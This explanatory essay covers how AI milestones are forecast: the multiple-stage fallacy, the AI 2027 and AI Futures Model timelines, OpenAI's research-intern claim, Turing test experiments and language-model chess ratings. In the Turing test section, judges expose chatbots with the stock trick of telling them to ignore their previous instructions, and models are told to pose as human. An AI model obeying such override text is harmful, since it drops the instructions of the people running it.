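The first five steps alone multiply to 1.1%, so the answer would still be only about 1% if nothing could derail progress.

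Halving the chance of failure at each later step makes the result 23 times as high, though none of the new figures looks extreme. If only the second to fifth steps change, the result is 5.4%. Someone who thinks Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are moderately too pessimistic at every step therefore gets a very different forecast.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had already called the danger in this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". In his blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's objections and replies to them.

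Yudkowsky thinks people often multiply the probabilities that each step has today, when they should use each step's probability given that every earlier step has succeeded. Even people who know this rule adjust too little. They also overlook alternative routes, and so treat optional steps as necessary. People tend to pick middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Trump won it, although a 50% chance at each stage gives a 2% chance overall.

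Adjusting the chance of each step for the success of earlier steps can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that progress is hard and a 20% chance that it is easy. Each of ten steps has a 50% chance of success if progress is hard and a 90% chance if it is easy. The first step then has a 58% chance, and using 58% for every step gives a 0.4% chance that all ten succeed. But if the first five steps succeed, progress is probably easy, and the sixth has an 83% chance. With this adjustment made at every step, the chance that all ten succeed is 7%.

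Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that doctors will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional. For example, his estimate of the chance that the storage company would fail assumed that society had not collapsed. He also saw only one plausible route to revival, so he had no important alternatives to add. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine how the world would look after several uncertain steps had succeeded, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

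Kaufman defended multiplying by pointing to businesses that estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale. If 20% of a shop's visitors choose a product and 30% of those pay, 6% of visitors pay. The shop measured the 30% among people who had already chosen a product, but no such counts exist for AGI, so forecasters have to imagine the conditional probabilities.

Commenters raised similar objections to the AGI estimate in a forum discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. One said the estimate needlessly required every condition to be met, when unexpectedly good algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The commenter compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average as 1/2⁵, or 3%, by assuming that each quantity has to be above its own average. If the quantities follow bell curves, the correct answer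 is 50%.

A co-author replied that they had multiplied "cascading conditional probabilities" and that their unconditional figures for some steps would have been far lower. This answers the objection that they ignored dependence, but it does not fully answer the objection about compensation. Even perfect conditional probabilities give only the chance that all ten steps happen, and the probability of AGI is higher than that if it can arrive without one of them. However, the commenter acknowledged that the paper's estimate of running costs did allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

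They also disagreed about how much early success would help later. The commenter expected AI systems to become good at research within a couple of years of training and then to speed up everything else. The co-author accepted that this could happen and was open to a higher figure for fast learning. But the co-author thought practice in the real world would be slow, because self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also pointed out that an AGI cannot help build the chips needed to train it, though weaker AI systems can.

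Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if every step is necessary and the forecaster estimates each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. To test whether a step is necessary, the forecaster can try to describe a world where the final milestone has happened without it. By this test, cheap robots are necessary for transformative AGI because many valuable tasks are physical, but they would not be necessary if the milestone covered only office work.

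Adding alternative routes can cause the opposite error, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. With five routes that each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41% if they are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together.

### Adding up the gaps in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems learn to do the coding for AI research and then the rest of the research, and finally surpass people at everything.

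*Timelines Forecast*, a supporting paper by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This system would do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer. One of their methods starts with RE-Bench, a set of scored AI research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, which suggested that AI would outscore about 95% of human attempts in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

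| Still to be mastered | Lifland's median, in months | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 2 to 144 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 0.5 to 18 |
| Work without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 0.8 to 45 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4 |
| The actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 1 to 48 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 1 to 30 |

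The medians add up to 42.5 months. The median total should be somewhat longer, because a gap can run years over its median but only months under it. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that the gaps tend to be long or short together, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely. They then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up its own development along the way.

This method gave a median of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland chose 2030 and Jurkovic 2028, both later than the scenario's date of March 2027. A month after publication, Lifland moved the method's median to 2030. He and Jurkovic later disclosed a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives. In one example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The bug shifted the median by about nine months.

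Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supposed that the superhuman coder does arrive in March 2027 and estimated the stages after it.

| Stage | Speed-up of AI research | Time to the next stage with only human researchers | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which does the best researcher's whole job | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
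| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, far better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | | April 2028 |

For each gap, they estimated how long people would need without AI help or extra computing power, then divided that time by the speed-up. Four years of work takes about ten months at five times the speed and two months at 25 times. The speed rises gradually from five to 25 times, and their simulation gave a median of about four months.

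The four-year estimate combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a full researcher. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training exercises, which people could build in about two years, and a 30% chance that it would need both the exercises and much more computing power, which would take about five years in all. The remaining 30% was the chance that people would have to solve a scientific problem first, which would also take about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland were far less certain about the later gaps, and their 80% range for the last one runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

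Each stage speeds up the next because AI systems take over more of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. If coding were half of the work, research overall would be less than twice as fast. They added up several separate gains to reach their overall factor of five. A superhuman researcher would also choose better experiments, which is why their factor rises to 25 at that stage.

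### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced these calculations in December 2025. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a project's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will arrive by extending a trend in AI's *time horizon*, measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that AI completes at a given success rate. The forecasters have to guess how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

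The next stage depends on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Once an AI matches the top human researcher's taste, it can do all AI research without people. What happens after that depends on whether AI systems improve their taste faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months, and an unlimited number would take 20 months. In the median case of the new model, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if better taste is the only cause, so five would take about 45 months if the first again took six. Extra computing power shortens this, and in 38% of simulations the doublings speed up even without it.

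With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in one of the older models to December 2031 in the new one. Most of the change came from correcting how the forecasters modelled AI's help with research. For example, in the old model they had not accounted for further software improvements getting harder to find.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount, partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements. A later AI Futures Project update moved the dates slightly earlier.

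Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information and expected his next revision to move his forecast earlier. A forecaster who already expects to revise in one direction should normally do so at once, so his December median was probably later than he really believed.

### Criticisms and replies

The automated coder's date depends heavily on whether time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace or double at an increasing rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and argued that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle which is right. AI Futures Project had reported a smaller shift. Assuming steady doubling moved Kokotajlo's date five years later, to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster pace of recent years. METR's alternative treats coding and research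 taste as a single skill, so it needs fewer guesses but cannot show how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

Another criticism is that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, its author imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would remain at human speed. Research as a whole could then never get more than 100 times faster, which is less than the 250-fold and 2,000-fold speed-ups in *AI 2027*.

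A defender replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the job, so no such activities remain. The critic accepted that their argument had rested mainly on misreading the milestones. But AI may take much longer to reach a stage that includes every skill research turns out to need, so the disagreement becomes one about timing. The defender also thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments could be very important, though AI systems with excellent taste might get over 100 times as much out of each experiment.

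The same critic cited Hofstadter's law, a joke rule that every project takes longer than planned, even when the plan allows for the law. Hofstadter introduced it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when writing about computer chess, where forecasters kept predicting that a computer would be champion in ten years. One of the AI 2027 forecasters replied that three years earlier his median forecast for AGI had been around 2060, and that he had since moved it to about 2031 because AI had progressed faster than he expected.

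Chess also came up in *Comments on AI 2027*. A critic argued that people are bad at guessing which skills a task requires, so they discover new gaps as soon as AI closes the old ones. The reply was that earlier tests were more obviously remote from general intelligence, with the concession that chess is a warning, since people once thought mastering it would take general intelligence. Lifland allowed 5.5 months out of 42.5 for anything overlooked, which is small if each solved problem tends to reveal another.

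### Could the stages arrive out of order?

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that a superhuman coder "cannot come after" a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of AI research. This is containment, as winning a match contains winning a game. Superintelligence likewise includes AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic also defined each milestone after RE-Bench as the previous one plus a further requirement. By definition, these stages cannot occur in reverse order, though several could arrive at once.

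The models' substantive predictions are that there will be gaps between the stages and that AI systems at each stage will do much of the work of reaching the next. If human researchers, with little help from AI, built a system far better than people at everything, all the stages would arrive on the same day. The definitions would allow that order, but the models' account of how one stage leads to another would be wrong.

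Skills can also arrive in an unexpected order even when the named stages don't. An AI might choose experiments better than any person while still writing poor code. It would count as neither a superhuman coder nor a superhuman researcher, but it would contradict the assumption that AI masters coding first.

Two stages in the newer model could arrive in either order. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than people at AI research, while a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" at least matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could be far ahead at research but mediocre at law, or it could match the experts in every field without being far ahead at research.

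In the AI Futures Project model, the timing of one stage is evidence about the later ones. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of the simulations where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure this link is real, because if the coder arrives late, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and later progress might be extremely fast.

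### OpenAI's research intern

These stages are of little use to a forecaster unless someone can tell when AI has reached them. OpenAI provided a test case with a more modest milestone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines in October 2025 of September 2026 for an AI assistant that works at the level of a research intern and March 2028 for a stronger system that is a researcher in its own right.

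On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had its research intern, "according to our measurements". The term refers to a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI reported that its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek noted that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers were also running more experiments, but OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before.

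The success rates are closer to the definition. They rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, according to an AI system that OpenAI used to judge the results. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Human interns need help too, so this does not refute the claim. Still, the definition includes tasks of a few days, which are longer than these.

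The announcement does not give a minimum success rate or a limit on human help, so an outsider cannot check whether the system passed. OpenAI built the system, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, whereas IBM paid outside officials to oversee its match against Kasparov. Someone who bet in 2025 that OpenAI would *announce* a research intern by September 2026 has won, but a bet that an AI would complete most three-day research tasks without help could not be settled from these figures. To settle that bet, the two sides would have needed to agree in advance on the tasks, the pass mark and an independent judge.

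The claim is also little evidence about the goal for 2028. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. These skills are called research taste in the AI Futures Model, and an intern that follows directions does not need them.

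## What tests of AI systems show about dependence between abilities

A single counterexample can refute the claim that one ability strictly requires another, so tests of existing systems can give firmer evidence about dependence than surveys or markets, as long as someone has tested the same system on both tasks.

### The 2025 Turing test experiment

Jones and Bergen ran their side-by-side Turing test with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, as either the judge or the human contestant. The judge held both conversations at once on a split screen and had at most five minutes before deciding. The 1,023 games analyzed had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

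The main candidates were two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, the experiment included OpenAI's older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The software delayed each reply to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

Jones and Bergen instructed all three language models to convince the judge that they were human. In most of their games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona. The Prolific version described an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, usually wrote fewer than five words at a time, never ended a sentence with a full stop and did not claim to know much about the world. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models.

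The table gives the share of games in which the judge chose the AI system as the human.

| System | Persona | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona doubled its score in a short Turing test. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions and ELIZA cannot. A system's score in such a test is therefore a poor measure of its other abilities.

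A system passes if its score is not significantly below 50%, which is easier to achieve with fewer games. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona passed by winning 32 of 76 games, but it would have failed with the same win rate over 200 games. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so its pass did not depend on the small number of games. ELIZA's low score shows that the judges were not simply guessing.

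Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning, which would include any questions about chess, in only 12%. Verdicts were more accurate than average when judges chose a contestant as human for *not* knowing something. Solving a hard chess problem might therefore have revealed that a model was a machine. This is consistent with the expectation of some AGI-09 experts that machines would have to hide their superiority.

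### Whether a five-minute pass counts

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test reliably only when given a persona, so some of the credit might belong to the people who wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference", because ELIZA's results also depend on its programmer and a developer could train a model to behave like the persona without instructions. Their answer is good if the milestone is that some machine passes, but less helpful for forecasting how an ordinary chatbot would do.

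The judges were not specialists and earned nothing extra for being right. Those who knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate. Judges did best when they said something strange to see how the contestant would react, or used a standard trick such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. A judge who arrived with a list of such tricks would be harder to fool, so an adversarial test is likely to be harder to pass than this one, even at the same length.

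AI systems did worse in earlier experiments. In Human or Not, an online game of two-minute chats, players correctly identified bots 60% of the time, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). *Who are you?* (2026) reports that GPT-4, given the best instructions Jones and Bergen had found by then, was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. Judges in both experiments talked to one contestant at a time, so these figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4.5's 73%.

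More recent studies have tried other formats. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), 1,904 people judged answers from humans and GPT-4, and another 1,920 judged answers from humans and GPT-5. Each person made only one judgment, so nobody could improve with practice. The two models also acted as judges. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test in which several people and AI systems talk together, because a judge with two separate chats can't see how a contestant behaves in a group.

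None of these tests lasted close to the two hours per interview that Kurzweil and Kapor's bet requires. Jones and Bergen suggested longer tests as future work, and their own later games lasted up to 15 minutes. Passing a five-minute test is weak evidence that a machine could pass a two-hour one. If a judge has a 5% chance of catching the machine in each five-minute stretch, the machine gets through all 24 stretches only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴). By October 2026 no machine had passed a trial under the bet's rules.

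### Language models at the chessboard

In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform, held a three-day knockout chess tournament for eight language models. According to the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, the models received no tools and no help checking their moves. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. A commentator quoted in the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* had thought Grok by far the strongest player until it began to blunder on the last day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said the company had spent almost no effort on chess and that Grok's earlier wins were a side effect.

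The Spectator called the play "woeful", but noted that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. A knockout has too few games to rank the models reliably, so Google planned to base its ranking on a separate contest in which every model plays every other many times (*Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*).

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) gave models more help. At each turn, a model could request a text diagram of the board and a list of legal moves. It then had to send its move in a standard format, and it lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that played random legal moves.

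| Result against a random mover | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0% | 2.8% |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. Models without this training rarely lost on the board, but they hardly ever won either. GPT-4o, for example, drew 27 of its 30 games and won one. It could choose legal moves from a list for 100 moves but rarely found a checkmate, even against an opponent with no plan.

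The strongest reasoning model that Kolasani and colleagues tested against a chess engine was o3 at its low setting, with an estimated rating of 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com. The format of the test had a large effect. When the researchers removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score against an opponent that moved at random fell from 62% to 37%, but o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%. Some failures therefore reflect difficulty with the tools rather than with chess.

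The newest ratings come from ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that estimates the ratings models would have on the chess website Lichess. Models receive the board and the moves so far. According to ChessBenchLLM, a model that plays an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. These are some of the ratings in mid-November 2026.

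| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium setting | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high setting | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 99.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 99.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 99.2% |
| Random mover | | 400 | Fixed | 100% |
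| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 83.5% |

GPT-4 rates below the random mover because it so often makes illegal moves. If each move has an 86.9% chance of being legal, a player has a 0.4% chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal one. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 99.5%, the chance is 82%. A single error matters less in a short conversation, where a contestant can say something odd and still seem human.

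Many of these ratings are based on few games (13 for Gemini 4 Carbon), and they vary between leaderboards. In April, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, cited a leaderboard that rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869, but ChessBenchLLM rates the model at 2178 on its high setting. Still, the best models have clearly improved. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. About twenty entries on ChessBenchLLM are now rated above Maia-1100.

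AI scores on chess puzzles have risen similarly. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that no leading model had solved 40% of them. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The best two of five human players solved 75% of a somewhat harder sample.

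### Dependence in each direction

Deep Blue showed that champion-level chess does not require the ability to converse. GPT-4 provides evidence on the reverse question, whether humanlike conversation requires skill at chess. It has results on both tasks, whereas GPT-4.5, the more obvious example, has no rating on ChessBenchLLM. Judges who met one contestant at a time called GPT-4 human about half the time, though less often than they did real people. At chess, it does worse than a player that moves at random. A system can come close to passing as human in a short conversation without being able to finish a legal game of chess.

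That is stronger evidence than the earlier argument that a judge can't expect a contestant to play like Kasparov. It suggests that a contestant in a short test doesn't need even beginner's chess. A two-hour test might require some chess, since the judge would have time to suggest a game.

The results also reverse the order of the two milestones if only general-purpose systems count. A general-purpose language model passed a short Turing test in 2025. Such models can also talk about poetry, as Hofstadter expected a champion program to do, but more than a year after that test, none that plays without a chess engine was anywhere near champion level. ChessBenchLLM's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2132 on FIDE's rating scale, which implies an expected score of 1.6% per game against Kasparov at his peak of 2851.

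These counterexamples rule out strict preconditions, but abilities may still be linked more weakly. Reasoning models are much better at chess than other language models, and Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between chess results and scores in a programming test. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which belongs to an older series than GPT-4 but came out six months after it, plays far better chess. It may have learned more from records of chess games, but the ratings can't show why.

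### How researchers measure correlation between abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general ability explained this. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI models by comparing their scores on many standard tests, called benchmarks.

A common measure is the rank correlation, here in the version named after Spearman. Rank n models on each of two tests, and let d be the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is

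ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Exactly opposite orders give −1. As an example, the next table compares the ChessBenchLLM ratings of six OpenAI models, all at the high setting, with their order of release. Release order is a crude measure of general ability, because newer models usually do better on most tests.

| Model | Release order | Chess rating | Chess rank, from weakest | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
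| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 1430 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 1072 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1148 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 378 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 1587 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 1996 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/210, or 0.49. For only the first four models, it is −0.8. Someone who calculated it from those four in May 2026 would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at chess as they improved at other things. A correlation based on so few models can reverse when two more come out.

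Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. But some pairs may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would produce a correlation of 0.8 or more about 7% of the time.

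Another method, principal component analysis, combines each model's scores into a weighted sum, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. A second sum then captures as much as possible of what is left. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first sum, called the first component, accounted for about half of the variance. In similar analyses of human mental tests, the first component typically accounts for between 40% and 60%.

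If every pair of 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would account for (1 + 14 × 0.73)/15, or 75%. The lower figure is compatible with the correlations because the two analyses used different benchmarks, and one used ranks while the other used scores. The component analysis included only models with at least eight scores and filled in missing scores from those of similar models. This may have made the models look more alike than they are.

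The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, and relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Other researchers have found different numbers of general abilities. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models. Ilić found one general factor, while Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the difference partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability. A set of mostly mathematics and coding problems can't show whether a separate social ability exists.

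Epoch AI uses the common pattern to build its Capabilities Index, which combined 39 benchmarks when it published the component analysis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D on the same scale. Epoch AI relates them with an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its usual form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

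where s determines how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. The Elo formula for chess has the same shape, with an opponent's rating in place of D. This lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests together.

Epoch AI reports index scores to two decimal places, but they are uncertain by several points. It puts GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, at 140.85, with a range of about 136 to 146, and GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, at 148.96, with a range of about 146 to 155. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the scale to IQ, because the size of a point depends on how the statistical model works. A ten-point rise in one year may not be the same amount of progress as a ten-point rise in another.

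### Why a high correlation does not show dependence

Two abilities can be strongly correlated across models simply because both improve over time. Suppose each ability rises by one unit a year, and each model differs from the two trends by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The abilities are then connected only through the release date. The correlation is 0.92 across models released evenly over six years, but only 0.25 across models released evenly over one year.

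Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. One of its reading benchmarks includes only models released since December 2024, so that ranking has more room to differ from those on other tests. Release date is partly a proxy for how much computing power and data developers used, which are shared drivers like the pace of progress in the earlier example with a fast and a slow world.

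Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the single large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

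In the deep world, a breakthrough in mathematics should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance that an AI will pass a two-hour Turing test, whereas in the contingent world it may show only that a company has paid for more mathematics training. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests that we are in the contingent world, but Epoch AI cautions that such training might still improve other abilities.

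The choice of benchmarks creates further problems. People pay more attention to tests that the best models fail, and developers then try to improve their models' scores on them. Epoch AI suggests checking whether an unusual test that developers have not trained for still correlates with the general component. Chess is a reasonable candidate, though nobody knows how much chess is in each model's training data. The fall in chess rating from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is too large to be noise, and it shows that a company can release a newer model that is much worse at something.

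Unlike a correlation, a precondition also runs in only one direction. If research mathematics required good chess, some models could be good at chess and bad at mathematics, but none could be good at mathematics and bad at chess. To test such a claim, a researcher should look for an exception, which would matter more than the correlation across all the other models.

The order in which AI systems reach two milestones depends on how difficult the tests are and where each pass mark lies, so even a perfect correlation between scores would not show which milestone comes first. Two tests can rank every model identically even when one is so much easier that models master it years earlier.

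Experiments can give better evidence of causes. *ChessArena* reports that after extra chess training, the play of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, approached that of much larger reasoning models. A language model therefore doesn't need to be very large to play chess well. Testing the model's conversation and mathematics before and after the training could show whether learning chess helps with either.

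### Achievements in an unexpected order

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. In July 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 83% (34 of 41 problems). In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra and described the test as saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

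GPT-6 Astra's chess rating converts to about 1763 on the FIDE scale, the level of an ordinary club player. Far more people can play chess that well than could solve most of the Tier 4 problems. A forecaster who went by how hard each task is for people would have expected a general-purpose system to become a chess master long before it solved research problems.

ARC-AGI-3 looks like the reverse case. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people could solve, with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every leading AI system scored below 1%, according to R&D World. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A forecaster who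 concluded from the March scores that language models could not solve such games would have been wrong within the year.

| Achievement | Special-purpose system | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | Not close by November 2026, without a chess engine |
| Passing a five-minute side-by-side Turing test | | 2025 |
| Solving nearly all FrontierMath Tier 4 problems | | 2026 |
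| Winning the Kurzweil–Kapor test | | Still open in October 2026 |

Under the bet's rules, research-level mathematics came before the long Turing test. This reverses the human order, since most people can talk for two hours but very few can do research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra is evidence that a model can solve nearly all of FrontierMath without playing champion-level chess, but it does not show that this model would fail a two-hour interview.

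Differences in effort could explain part of this order. A computer can check a mathematical answer in seconds, so developers can train on huge numbers of problems and announce the result the same day. Chess games are just as easy to score, but a company that wants strong chess can use an existing engine. A trial for the bet takes much longer to run, and developers gain little from teaching a model to pretend to be bad at mathematics.
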